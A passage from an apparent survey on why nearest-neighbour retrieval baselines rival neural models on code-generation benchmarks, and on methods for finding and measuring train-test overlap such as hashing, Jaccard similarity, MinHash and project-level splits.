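Tao and colleagues attribute NNGen's success on the other data to duplicates. In the original test set, 29.13% of the messages also occur in the training set, but only 4.67% of the commits share both their diff and their message with a training commit. In the cleaned test set, these shares are 16.02% and 5.16%. Cleaning removed many repeated messages but few complete duplicates, whose number fell only from about 140 to about 130 as the test set shrank from 3,000 commits to 2,521.

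Complete duplicates are too rare to account for most of NNGen's score on the original data. Repeated messages attached to similar diffs are a more likely explanation. The counts exclude messages that differ by a word or two.

The comparison is consistent with the duplicate explanation but does not prove it, because the CoDiSum data differ in other ways. They exclude every commit that did not change source code, whereas more than 70% of the changes in Jiang's dataset are to other files, such as build settings and documentation. They also omit punctuation and very short messages. Any of these filters could lower NNGen's score, and the restriction to source code suits a model designed to read it.

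NNGen could still lead on larger datasets after bot messages were removed. Tao and colleagues collected 450,000 commits in each of five programming languages, from the 100 most-starred projects in each, and filtered out noisy messages. With a random split, NNGen had the highest average B-Norm score, 17.82, against 16.74 for the neural model PtrGNCMsg. NNGen led in Java, C#, C++ and Python but not in JavaScript. The ranking changes when the same data are split by project or by time.

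They also raised NNGen's B-Norm score on the cleaned data from 23.07 to 24.03 by counting sequences of up to four words instead of single words and by smoothing the BLEU score used to pick the final neighbour.

CC2Vec was supposed to retrieve messages using vectors learned by a neural network. Tao and colleagues suspected that the scores in the CC2Vec paper came from code that instead picked the neighbour by its BLEU similarity to the new diff, without using the learned vectors. When they changed the code to follow the paper's description, the score dropped significantly. If they were right, the published result is further evidence for word matching rather than for learned representations.

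### Comments

For comment generation, Gros and colleagues compared their off-the-shelf search engine with other researchers' published scores for neural models. BLEU variants and tokenization differ between the rows below, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Retrieval | Best neural model listed |
|---|---|---|
| DocString1 (Python) | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| DeepCom1 (Java) | 45.6 | 44.6 |
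| DocString2 (Python) | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| FunCom1 (Java) | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| FunCom2 (Java) | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| DeepCom2f (Java) | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| CodeNN (C#) | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| German–English news | 2.2 | 42.7 |

Retrieval scored higher than the neural models on three of the seven code datasets, but two of those wins were by a point or less. The large win, on DocString1, was over a basic network from 2017. On a different version of the same Python data, the Transformer, a newer type of network, practically tied with retrieval.

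Gros and colleagues suggested that redundancy explains the pattern. Copying fails on the CodeNN data, which pair C# snippets with question titles from Stack Overflow, where users discourage repeated questions. It also fails on the news translation data, which people assembled by hand. But Gros and colleagues presented this explanation as speculation and did not test it by removing duplicates.

Projects shared between training and test data cannot fully explain retrieval's results. FunCom keeps each project on one side of the split, and retrieval still came within two points of the best neural model there. On DeepCom2f, which is also split by project, it was 5.5 points behind. That gap is hard to interpret because retrieval's score depended heavily on how the projects were divided, ranging from 20.6 to 48.4 across the ten splits.

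Repetitive phrasing is another possible explanation. Comments reuse stock phrases such as "returns true if" and "factory method for" far more than news text does. When Gros and colleagues replaced the most frequent three-word sequences with random words, BLEU fell more on most of the comment datasets than on the translation data. A copied comment can therefore match several words of the reference even if the two functions are unrelated.

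Gros and colleagues measured how similar comments on related code are. They drew 5,000 random pairs of methods from 1,000 large GitHub projects, with both methods in a pair from the same class, and scored one method's comment against the other's. The average was about 21 BLEU, close to the best published results on some benchmarks. Pairs from different projects scored about 3. The researchers had removed overloaded methods and short methods that only read or set a value, so the result does not come from the most obvious repeats.

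Under a random split, other methods from a test method's class often remain in the retrieval pool. Copying the comment from any of them, not just the most similar one, might give a respectable score. Gros and colleagues caution that their sample differs from the benchmarks, so the 21 points cannot be subtracted from a published result.

They drew 10,000 random pairs from each dataset and measured whether pairs with more similar inputs had more similar outputs. Among pairs with some similarity on both sides, the rank correlation was 0.70 for German–English translation and at most 0.15 for code and comments. The low correlation for code does not rule out effective copying, because it describes typical pairs of functions, which are rarely near-duplicates, while a nearest-neighbour baseline uses only the closest match.

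### Test assertions

Retrieval outperformed the neural model more clearly on test assertions. The comparison is between ATLAS, the neural model that Watson and colleagues trained for this task, and the nearest-neighbour baseline of Yu and colleagues. The baseline uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of words that occur in either.

*Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation* compares the two on a pair of datasets. The smaller has 156,760 examples and derives from the data used for ATLAS. It leaves out assertions containing a word that is neither in the input nor in the model's vocabulary, since ATLAS could not have produced them. Yu and colleagues thought this made the task unrealistically easy, so they put the omitted cases back, for a total of 265,420. Exact match was as follows:

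| | ATLAS | Nearest-neighbour baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset | 31.42% | 36.26% |
| Larger dataset | 21.66% | 37.90% |

Adding the difficult words lowered the neural model's score by almost ten points but did not lower the baseline's, which fits the earlier explanation about rare names. The filter on the smaller dataset had therefore hidden most of the baseline's advantage, which was five points on the original benchmark and sixteen with the difficult words included.

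The remaining errors were often small. On both datasets, about two thirds of the retrieved assertions were correct or within five word edits of the correct one. More than a third of the test examples had an exact answer available to copy.

That establishes an overlap in answers, but its cause is less certain. Duplicates had been removed from the smaller dataset, so identical examples should not be responsible. Similar tests from the same project are a plausible cause. Assertions are also short, averaging 12 or 13 tokens, so developers could easily write the same one independently. The comparison does not report how many of the matches came from the same project.

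A later paper, *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), uses the same two datasets and gives two examples that show some projects appear in both the training and test data. In one, the test example is a method named `test25` from the OpenDDAL project, and its nearest training example is `test24`, which calls the same method under test. The input array has one zero in `test24` and two in `test25`, and the correct assertions differ by a single number. In the other, from the OWLAPI project, the neighbour found by matching words belongs to the same class as the test, but its assertion is wrong for that test because it compares two records, while the test checks that an identifier exists. Both examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such pairs are.

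### Code review, code prediction and question answering

In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change and comments on it. CommentFinder (Hong, Tantithamthavorn and Thongtanunam, ESEC/FSE 2022) recommends such comments by retrieval. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) classifies it as a nearest-neighbour method over word counts. CommentFinder looks for a similar changed method and reuses the old comment without adapting it to the new code.

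Hong and colleagues evaluated CommentFinder on 151,019 changed methods. Its top recommendation was correct 32% more often than an earlier neural model's, and it was 49 times faster. These figures do not measure how much of the lead depended on overlap, so overlap remains a suspected cause. Heumüller and Ortmeier found that comparisons with such simple methods were unusual. Of the 24 systems for automating code review that they surveyed, 15 had been compared only with other models that are hard to interpret.

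The cached n-gram models of Hellendoorn and Devanbu are part of the same history, although they predict one token at a time instead of copying a whole answer. They count token sequences and favour those from nearby files. Hellendoorn and Devanbu found that these adapted models predicted code better than two kinds of recurrent neural network, which read code one token at a time. An n-gram model can add the counts from a new file immediately, whereas a network needs further training to change its weights.

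The role of local repetition is unusually clear here because Hellendoorn and Devanbu tested the current file and the nearby folders separately, and each improved the predictions. The models received nearby files by design, not through an accident of the data split, because they represent a tool that can read the project it is working on. Neural models later caught up, and in 2020 *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* reported that networks that build words from smaller pieces beat the previous best models on Java, C and Python.

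Overlap can have the same effect outside code. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three popular sets of factual questions. They found that 60–70% of the test answers also appear in the training sets, and that about 30% of the test questions have a near-duplicate there, often a paraphrase. Simple nearest-neighbour models, which return the answer to the most similar training question, beat a version of the neural network BART that answered from its weights alone.

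Lewis and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause than the early commit and comment studies because they divided the test questions by overlap with the training data and scored each part separately. All the models they tested did far worse on questions they could not have memorised, including the neural networks, which could in principle have maintained their scores. A nearest-neighbour model must score zero when the right answer is absent from the training set, so all its success comes from repeated answers.

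### Hybrids of retrieval and generation

Researchers soon began to combine the two methods, and the hybrids usually beat pure copying. *Context-Aware Retrieval-Based Deep Commit Message Generation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoRec, which uses a trained network to find the most similar training diff, then uses that diff to adjust the probability of each word in the new message. CoRec's BLEU was 19% higher than NNGen's on average across two datasets. Rencos, a comment generator by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, also beat retrieval-only methods, including NNGen, on its Python and Java data.

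The first hybrids for test assertions succeeded mostly by copying. Yu and colleagues' system, Integration, retrieves an assertion, replaces individual words that do not seem to fit, and falls back on ATLAS if the result still looks incompatible with the test. According to *Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation*, the retrieval side supplied 65% of Integration's answers on the smaller dataset and 80% on the larger. Of the correct answers from that side, 83% and 92% were exact copies of the retrieved assertion. When the retrieved assertion needed one word changed, the system got it right only about a fifth of the time.

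The same paper introduced EditAS, which trains a network to rewrite the retrieved assertion based on how the old and new tests differ. The network can add and delete words as well as replace them.

Newer hybrids start from a model pretrained on a large amount of code. RetriGen, from Zhang and colleagues, uses CodeT5, a network with 220 million parameters pretrained on public code. RetriGen searches for a similar test using both shared words and the network's own representation of the code, then gives CodeT5 the new test and the retrieved assertion. AG-RAG, from largely the same group, goes further by training the retriever and the generator together, so that the retriever learns which examples help the generator (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training*).

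Both papers also tested CodeT5 without any retrieved example. These are the exact-match scores:

| System | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 31.42% | 21.66% |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 36.26% | 37.90% |
| Integration | 46.54% | 42.20% |
| EditAS | 53.46% | 44.36% |
| CodeT5 without retrieval, RetriGen study | 58.71% | 48.19% |
| RetriGen | 64.09% | 51.22% |
| CodeT5 without retrieval, AG-RAG study | 61.06% | 46.00% |
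| AG-RAG | 64.59% | 56.33% |

CodeT5 without retrieval beats the nearest-neighbour baseline by more than 20 points on the smaller dataset and by at least 8 on the larger. So copying no longer outperforms the neural model on these datasets once the model is pretrained.

Retrieval still helps, adding 3 to 5 points in RetriGen. In AG-RAG it added 3.5 points on the smaller dataset and more than 10 on the larger, where rare words are more common. The smaller gains deserve some caution because the two studies' scores for CodeT5 alone differ by about two points. The content of the retrieved example clearly matters, since Zhang and colleagues found that the generator did worse with random training examples than with none.

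The hybrids' results count against the claim that copying is the best available method, but hybrids can also benefit from overlap. In the OpenDDAL example, RetriGen corrected the one wrong number in the assertion from `test24`, while the earlier systems returned the assertion unchanged. This improves on copying, but it relies on having the neighbouring test in the retrieval pool. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeT5 without retrieval on the same training set, so its higher overall score could reflect a higher score on overlapping examples (N_o) as well as on the rest (N_n).

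Zhang and colleagues queried the datasets and confirmed that the evaluation and training sets did not overlap. Given the OpenDDAL pair, they must have used a stricter definition of overlap than shared projects or similar tests.

### Retrieval beside larger language models in 2025

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, training only a small add-on of 4 million parameters to save memory. Given one retrieved assertion for each test, the model reached 64.86% exact match. They report this result for the larger dataset, but they also call it comparable to AG-RAG's, which would fit the smaller dataset better. On either dataset, it is well above the 36–38% from pure copying. The setup does not separate the model's contribution from that of the retrieved assertion.

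The gap is much narrower in code review. *When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and CodeGemma) on two datasets of review comments. Llama 3.1 did best when it wrote its own comments after reading retrieved examples, without fine-tuning, with BLEU scores of 12.32 and 12.96. CommentFinder, a nearest-neighbour method from 2022, appears to have scored 9.47 and 12.71, which puts it about a quarter of a point behind on the second dataset.

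Such low scores are weak evidence that the comments are equally useful, because reviewers can object to the same code in many ways and BLEU compares each comment with only one reviewer's wording. The exact-match results for assertions are easier to interpret, since most assertions can be written in fewer ways.

Retrieval helped the models most when they had not been trained on review data. After fine-tuning, the gains were smaller, and CodeGemma improved only marginally. This may be partly because fine-tuning teaches a model some of the phrases and conventions that the retrieved examples would otherwise supply.

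These are small models by the standards of late 2026, so the results are little evidence of how copying compares with the strongest current systems. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o because OpenAI had not released them for fine-tuning. They also preferred open models because of data leakage, since outsiders cannot easily check whether a closed model has already seen the test examples.

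## Finding and counting overlap between training and test data

When researchers have the training set, they can search it for copies of the test examples. Looser matching finds more of the overlap, but it also flags more pairs that merely look alike. The reported share of duplicates therefore depends on the matching method and on which parts of the examples researchers compare. In the commit data described above, for instance, far more test messages than complete test commits also appear in the training set.

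### Exact and normalised hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length. Identical files always get the same string and different files almost never do, so a program can find exact copies by looking up each test file's hash in a list of training hashes. The cleaning procedure in *Granite Code Models* (2024) starts this way, using the SHA-256 hash function.

Exact hashing misses a copy with an extra space or a new date in its licence notice, because changing one character changes the hash. The files it flags are identical, but a match may not mean much. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Máj and colleagues (2017) found 2.2 million copies of the empty file among 428 million files on GitHub.

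Normalising the text first catches copies with trivial edits. *Code2Doc* (2025), which describes a dataset of documented functions, removes comments and collapses white space before looking for identical functions. Lopes and colleagues also used a "token hash". They stripped comments, white space and punctuation, counted how often each remaining token occurred, and hashed the counts, ignoring token order. The token hash still misses a copy with one renamed variable, and it can match code that behaves differently, such as `return a - b` and `return b - a`.

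### Jaccard similarity

To tolerate small edits, a program has to measure how similar two pieces of code are. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the same ratio of shared to total distinct tokens that the assertion baseline uses:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take this short Python function:

```
def total(items):
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        result += item.price
    return result
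```

A second function is identical except that it adds up `item.weight`. Ignoring Python's keywords, the first function contains six distinct names and values: `total`, `items`, `result`, `0`, `item` and `price`. The second has `weight` instead of `price`. They share five of the seven names and values that appear in either function, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

A multiset also records how often each token occurs. To compute multiset similarity, we take the smaller and larger of the two counts for each token, then divide the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. Each function has ten tokens in total and nine match, so the multiset similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. If the functions instead differed in the name `result`, which occurs three times, the set similarity would still be 0.71 but the multiset similarity would drop to 7/13, or 0.54.

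### A detector for near-duplicate files

Allamanis built a detector on both measures, adapting an existing tool called SourcererCC. It works as follows:

1. Split each file into tokens and keep only identifiers (the names of variables, functions and types) and literals (fixed values such as 0).
2. Leave out files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens.
3. Build a set and a multiset of the tokens in each remaining file.
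4. Compare every pair of files. Two files are duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their sets is above 0.8 and that of their multisets is above 0.7.
5. Assume that similarity is transitive. If A duplicates B and B duplicates C, put all three in one group.

The detector would not flag the two Python functions, because they have only nine identifier tokens each and their set similarity is below 0.8. A nearest-neighbour baseline could still copy "Returns the total price of the items" from one to the other and get all but one word right. If each function had ten distinct tokens instead of six, the same renaming would give a set similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, and pass the set test. The thresholds are therefore stricter for short code.

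The detector also misses copies that have been systematically renamed and files copied into larger ones. If a file with 100 distinct tokens is part of another with 400, their similarity is only 0.25. The detector can also raise false alarms because it ignores operators. Replacing every `+` in a long file with `*` would not change the result.

False alarms seem to be rare. Allamanis read 100 random pairs of flagged files from each of two datasets and judged all 200 pairs to be real duplicates. Many were different versions of the same file, and most had the same file name. This is good evidence, although only one person judged the pairs. The sample contained only flagged pairs, so it doesn't indicate how many duplicates the detector missed.

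Step 5 is a shortcut that can join files with little in common through a long chain of versions. Two links with a set similarity of 0.8 each guarantee a similarity of only 0.6 between the files at the ends, and five links guarantee none. Allamanis found that this did not affect accuracy. Other procedures treat chains differently. For example, *Code2Doc* goes through the functions once and discards each one that resembles a function already kept, so the result can depend on their order. If function B resembles both A and C, starting with A removes B but may keep C, while starting with B removes both A and C.

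### MinHash for large collections

The detector took five hours to compare 112,000 JavaScript files, which is about 6 billion pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, so this approach soon becomes impractical. Lopes calculates in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub* that comparing 262 million JavaScript files at 10 milliseconds per comparison would take almost 22 million years. That figure counts each pair twice, and counting each pair once would reduce it to about 11 million years.

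MinHash replaces each set of tokens with a short signature. A program applies a random hash function to every token in the set and keeps only the smallest result. Every token in the union of two sets is equally likely to produce the smallest result, and the sets have the same minimum only when the token that produces it is in both. This happens with probability J, the Jaccard similarity of the sets. The program repeats the hashing with k different functions, and the share of matching minima estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). *aiXcoder-7B* (2024), which describes a code model, uses 256 functions and a similarity threshold of 0.85, at which the standard error is about 0.02.

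Signatures make each comparison cheap, but there are still too many pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them. It cuts each signature into bands and puts two files in the same bucket if any band matches exactly. With 32 bands of eight values, for example, the probability of sharing a bucket is

1 − (1 − J⁸)³²

A pair with J = 0.5 has a 12% chance of sharing a bucket, compared with 85% at 0.7 and over 99.9% at 0.85. With these settings and a threshold of 0.7, the search would miss about one in seven pairs at the threshold and would put some pairs far below it in the same bucket. *Granite Code Models* removes these false matches by calculating the Jaccard similarity of the files in each bucket, while *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) treats files that share a bucket as duplicates.

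Both use a threshold of 0.7, but which pairs reach it depends on the unit of comparison. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* compares sequences of five tokens. The two Python functions have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, when compared by single words, including keywords. When they are compared by sequences of five words, the similarity falls to 7/13, or 0.54, because the one changed name affects three of the ten sequences in each function. Only the first measure would therefore count them as duplicates.

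These procedures clean training data, but researchers can use the same buckets to look up test examples.

### Syntax trees and embeddings

A copy with all its variables renamed shares few tokens with the original but has the same structure. To find it, a program can parse both pieces of code into syntax trees, replace the names with placeholders and compare the trees. However, short functions that aren't copies often have the same structure too. For example, `getPrice` and `getWeight` may each only return one field, so their trees are identical even though their correct comments differ in the most important word. Tree comparison can also miss a copy with rearranged statements.

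Parsing is also a practical obstacle. Allamanis could process only 112,000 of the roughly 150,000 files in a JavaScript dataset because the parser failed on the rest. Diffs are harder to parse, since they contain fragments of code that may not form a complete program.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a piece of code. Comparing embeddings can match functions that do the same job even when their names and structure differ. But the result depends on the network, and no similarity score separates copies from code on a related topic. In the IIS example above, the network's closest match was useful for retrieval but was not a duplicate. Renaming can also cause errors in these networks, as the code search experiments with replaced identifiers showed.

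### Forks and copied libraries

Checking which project each example comes from finds overlap that text comparison may miss, such as two dissimilar files that use the same team's vocabulary. It also flags files that have nothing in common except their repository. Its main weakness is that one project can exist under several names.

A fork is a copy of a whole project made through GitHub, which records the link to the original, so researchers can easily exclude it. Unlabelled copies are harder to find. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, describes a check of an earlier study's dataset that found 33 projects with duplicate commits. Eighteen were related to Bitcoin, including litecoin, megacoin and memorycoin. These projects have different names but some of the same commit identifiers, because they share part of their history. The check misses files copied without their commit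 history.

Pasting is very common. Lopes and colleagues excluded forks from their 4.5 million projects, and only about 85 million of the 428 million files were distinct. Their abstract puts the share of copies at 70%, but these counts imply 80%. Máj, who worked on the study, gives the figures by language:

| Language | Files (millions) | Distinct by exact hash | Distinct by token hash | No near-duplicate at 80% similarity |
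|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 73 | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C/C++ | 62 | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 32 | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 262 | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of method matters most for Java, where exact hashing leaves twice as many files as 80% similarity does. Normalising adds little in any language.

Copied libraries account for most of the JavaScript figure. Only 6% of JavaScript projects include the folder `node_modules`, where a package manager puts the libraries a project needs, but those folders hold almost 70% of the files. Many near-duplicates come from code generators, such as the command that creates the starting files of a Django website.

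Splitting by project can leave the same library file in both the training and test data. Lopes and colleagues found that in 15% of JavaScript projects, every file also existed in another project. Choosing popular projects doesn't solve the problem. According to Máj, duplication among the 1,000 most popular projects was 9% for Java, 28% for Python, 41% for C++ and 44% for JavaScript. Jiang and colleagues took their commits from a list of popular projects like this one.

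### Duplicates in ten research datasets

Benchmarks contain less duplication than GitHub as a whole because researchers filter what they collect. Allamanis ran his detector on ten public datasets whose creators had all tried to remove exact copies. The third column gives the duplication factor d, the share of files that are surplus copies. The last column gives the expected share of test files with duplicates in the training set, if files are randomly split 60% for training and 40% for testing.

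| Dataset | Files (thousands) | Duplicates (d) | Cross-set duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| C#-19 | 28.3 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Concode (Java)* | 229.3 | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 1,853.7 | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Java-Small | 79.8 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Java-Large | 1,863.4 | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112.0 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Python-150k | 126.0 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1* | 105.2 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
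| Python docstrings v2* | 194.6 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Python Autocomplete* | 70.4 | 20.3% | 24.5% |

The datasets with an asterisk consist of single functions, which the detector treated as files. That may be one reason Concode has so much duplication, since two projects are more likely to share a function than a whole file. Allamanis notes that the other datasets might also show more duplication if they were split into functions. But the minimum length excludes short functions, so the survey does not cover the overloaded one-liners that are easiest to copy.

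Allamanis writes that the cross-set share is smaller than d, but in his table it is larger for all ten datasets. The larger share makes sense. Suppose that 40% of files belong to identical pairs. One file in each pair is surplus, so d is 20%. A test file from a pair has a 60% chance that its twin is in training, so 24% of all test files (60% of 40%) have a twin there. Java-Large, where most groups are pairs, almost exactly matches this example. Treating d as an upper limit on cross-set duplicates would therefore understate the overlap.

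When Java-Large files are assigned to training or test at random, the expected share of test files with a near-copy in the training set is 24.1%. Under the split by project that the dataset's creators provide, the share is 8.9%. Keeping projects whole removes more than half of the cross-set duplicates, but the remaining copies are in different projects, so only a comparison of the code itself can find them.

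### The baseline as an alarm

The nearest-neighbour baseline that Allamanis recommends as a warning sign is a different kind of check. It is cheap, and unlike a count of duplicates it measures whether a program can actually get credit by copying. However, he gives no number for doing "too well", and a high score has several possible causes:

- Duplicates: the training set contains the test example or a near-copy.
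- Shared project style: the two examples are different pieces of work, but they come from the same project and use its names and phrases, like `test24` and `test25` in the OpenDDAL example.
- A templated task: many answers follow the same pattern in every project, like the stock phrases in comments.
- A weak rival: the neural model is poor, like the basic network behind retrieval's biggest win on comments.

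A few extra runs can separate these causes. Researchers can first remove near-duplicates from the retrieval pool and measure how far the score falls. If they then remove the rest of the test example's project, any further drop comes from other material that the project's files share. The order matters because removing the project first would also remove the duplicates inside it. To test for a templated task, they can use the answer from a random training example as the prediction. If that scores well, the similarity search contributes little. Detecting a weak neural baseline requires a comparison with a stronger neural model, since changing the pool won't reveal it.

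A low score from the nearest-neighbour baseline does not rule out overlap. If 5% of test examples are duplicates and the rest are hard, copying every duplicate perfectly adds only five points of exact match. The baseline can also retrieve the wrong neighbour when a duplicate exists, while a neural model that has memorised the duplicate answers correctly.

### Checks in two benchmarks from 2026

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *MHRC-Bench*, a benchmark for completing hardware code, which describes the design of circuits. They collected 47,200 files from 583 repositories, deleted files in folders that usually hold copied libraries, removed exact copies of repositories, and assigned each repository to only one of the training, validation and test sets. For each example, they then joined the missing code and the code before and after it into one string, normalised the line endings and hashed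 the result. They removed any test example whose hash also occurred in the training set.

Hashing the full context, rather than only the missing code or only the prompt, detects a file that appears in both training and test data with gaps in different places, because the complete strings are still identical. But the check finds only exact matches, so it misses a circuit module that two repositories have copied from the same source if one copy has an extra comment and sits outside a recognised library folder.

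In *MHRC-Bench*, training on the benchmark's own training set raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match rate from almost zero to between 18% and 30%, depending on the language, when the model could see only the code before the gap. The paper's main comparisons do not include a nearest-neighbour baseline, which would give some idea of how much of this gain copying from the training set can explain.

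In *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) also checked for near-duplicates. Their new dataset for detecting malicious Python packages combines three public collections that could easily contain the same package. Before splitting the data, they merged or removed packages with the same name and version, the same archive hash or highly similar normalised code. They then put 80% of the packages in the training set and 20% in the test set, without dividing any package between the two.

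This catches lightly edited copies that an exact hash would miss, although the description gives no threshold for "highly similar". It can still miss more loosely related packages. Gao and colleagues print their system's reports on three malicious packages, hypedrop, pipcoloradds and pythonsqliteaddition. All three contain a routine named `auto_copy_wallet.address_swap`, apparently for replacing cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard, and anti-debugging code named `NoDebugg`. They look like variants of one piece of malware, but a split by package can put one in the training set and another in the test set.

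## Experiments that control the overlap

A count of duplicates shows how much a program could copy, but not how much copying raises its score. To measure that, researchers have to change the overlap and score the program again. Some have restricted the retrieval pool. Others have kept the training data fixed and removed duplicated examples from the test set or added them.

### Where NNGen finds its messages

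Etemadi and Monperrus (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours*, checked which projects NNGen copies from. They used the cleaned version of Jiang and colleagues' data, with 22,112 training commits and 2,521 test commits. That dataset doesn't record each commit's project, so they searched for each message among the 2 million original commits, which are labelled by project, and took the first match. This can identify the wrong project when two projects use the same message. They checked 30 matches by hand and found one error, on a commit with the message "Fix typo".

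They then ran NNGen as usual and noted the source of each copied message.

| Source of the copied message | Test commits | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Same project as the test commit | 1,520 (60%) | 13.13 |
| Another project | 949 (38%) | 3.29 |
| Unknown | 52 (2%) | 7.03 |
| All | 2,521 | 9.30 |

The groups reproduce the overall score:

(1,520 × 13.13 + 949 × 3.29 + 52 × 7.03) / 2,521 = 9.30

Messages from the same project make up 60% of the copies and contribute 85% of this total.

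The average of 9.30 is well below the 16.4 that NNGen scored on the same test set in the earlier comparisons, which pooled the n-gram counts across messages. Etemadi and Monperrus instead scored each message separately, without smoothing, and averaged the scores, so their averages mostly reflect how often NNGen copies a long phrase correctly.

The ten-point gap between the same project and other projects can't be due entirely to the source of the message, because the two groups contain different commits. A project whose developers repeatedly make the same kind of change will often supply the nearest diff for its own commits, and its messages are probably easier to predict anyway. A fair comparison needs the same test commits with different retrieval pools.

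### Restricting the retrieval pool

Etemadi and Monperrus made that comparison with two variants of NNGen. Simple-NNGen searches only the test commit's own project, and EXC-NNGen searches only the other projects. To ensure enough history to search, they kept only projects with more than 50 training commits, which left 1,665 test commits. The table gives BLEU with pooled counts, along with the precision for single words (p₁) and four-word sequences (p₄).

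| Retrieval pool | BLEU | p₁ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects (NNGen) | 17.06 | 28.5 | 12.5 |
| Same project only | 17.64 | 28.8 | 12.8 |
| Other projects only | 2.68 | 10.8 | 1.7 |

Removing the test commit's own project from the retrieval pool lowered NNGen's score by 84%, while removing all the other projects instead did not lower it. The size of the pool can't explain this difference, because NNGen did worse with the larger pool. The median project had only about 100 training commits, while the other projects together had thousands.

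Without the project's own commits, precision fell most for long phrases, dropping by 86% for four-word phrases and 62% for single words. Another project might use "Update version number" for the same kind of change that the invented Kettle project describes as "Bump version to 2.4", and the two messages share only the word "version".

The messages copied from other projects were also too short. The four precisions have a geometric mean of 3.17, so a BLEU of 2.68 implies a brevity penalty of about 0.85, which means the copied messages were about 14% shorter than the developers' own. The usual length of a message seems to vary by project too.

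Simple-NNGen's 0.58-point lead over NNGen is much less impressive. Etemadi and Monperrus give no significance test for it, and about a third of it comes from the brevity penalty, because NNGen's messages were slightly too short overall. It's safer to conclude that the other projects didn't help NNGen on these commits than that they hurt it.

Same-project copying may also have scored higher than it would in a test on all commits, because the 50-commit minimum excluded about a third of the test set, all from projects with less history to copy. Etemadi and Monperrus acknowledge that Simple-NNGen might fail on new projects. They add that popular projects, the source of all their data, are likely to have well-defined message formats, which would make copying easier.

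### Can a neural model learn from other projects?

Etemadi and Monperrus inferred from these scores that no existing technique learned much of value across projects. NNGen had beaten the neural models in earlier work, and Simple-NNGen now beat NNGen without using data from other projects.

A neural model could learn a great deal from other projects and still score below a program that copies from the right project, so its rank doesn't show which training examples it learned from. To find that out, researchers have to train the same network on different sets of projects.

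Tao and colleagues controlled the overlap using an encoder-decoder network from 2017, which takes a diff as input and generates a commit message word by word. For each of five programming languages, they picked a target project and set aside some of its commits for testing. They trained the network on other projects in the same language, on the target project, or on both, and always tested it on the same commits.

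| Training data | Java | C# | C++ | Python | JavaScript | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other projects only | 6.27 | 5.03 | 2.52 | 1.61 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Target project only | 9.35 | 28.82 | 8.47 | 7.28 | 18.33 | 14.45 |
| Both | 10.28 | 40.04 | 8.45 | 7.41 | 18.92 | 17.02 |
| Gain from adding other projects | 0.93 | 11.22 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 2.57 |

The network also relied heavily on training examples from the target project. It scored a quarter as high when trained only on other projects as when trained on the target project alone, even though the other projects probably provided far more examples, since the dataset has 100 projects per language.

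Adding other projects raised the average score from 14.45 to 17.02, which seems to contradict Etemadi and Monperrus, but C# accounts for 87% of that gain. Averaged over the other four languages, the score rose only from 10.86 to 11.27, and in C++ it fell very slightly.

It isn't clear why C# is different. Training on other C# projects alone gave only 5.03, which counts against the explanation that they contain copies of the target project's commits. The extra data may have helped the network make better use of the target project's commits, but it would be odd for that to happen in only one language. There was apparently just one target project per language, so the cause could be some quirk of the C# project. Tao and colleagues recommend training on both sources, which looks harmless for most languages, but the evidence that it helps comes mainly from C#.

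The network trained on other Java projects reached two thirds of the score it got from the target project's own commits. It had clearly learned something transferable, so the claim that no method learns across projects is literally false. But most of what it learned was redundant once it could also train on the target project. It is more accurate to say that, for these early methods, other projects usually added little when the target project's own history was available.

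The claim also dates from 2020. In *CommitBench*, Schall and Czinczoll (2024) collected a new set of commits from diverse projects and found that a Transformer pretrained on source code outperformed the other approaches. This suggests that a network can benefit from a large amount of other people's code, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of a better architecture. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) still list poor generalisation among the main weaknesses of earlier methods, and they turn to large language models given a few examples in the prompt.

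### Scoring one model with and without duplicates

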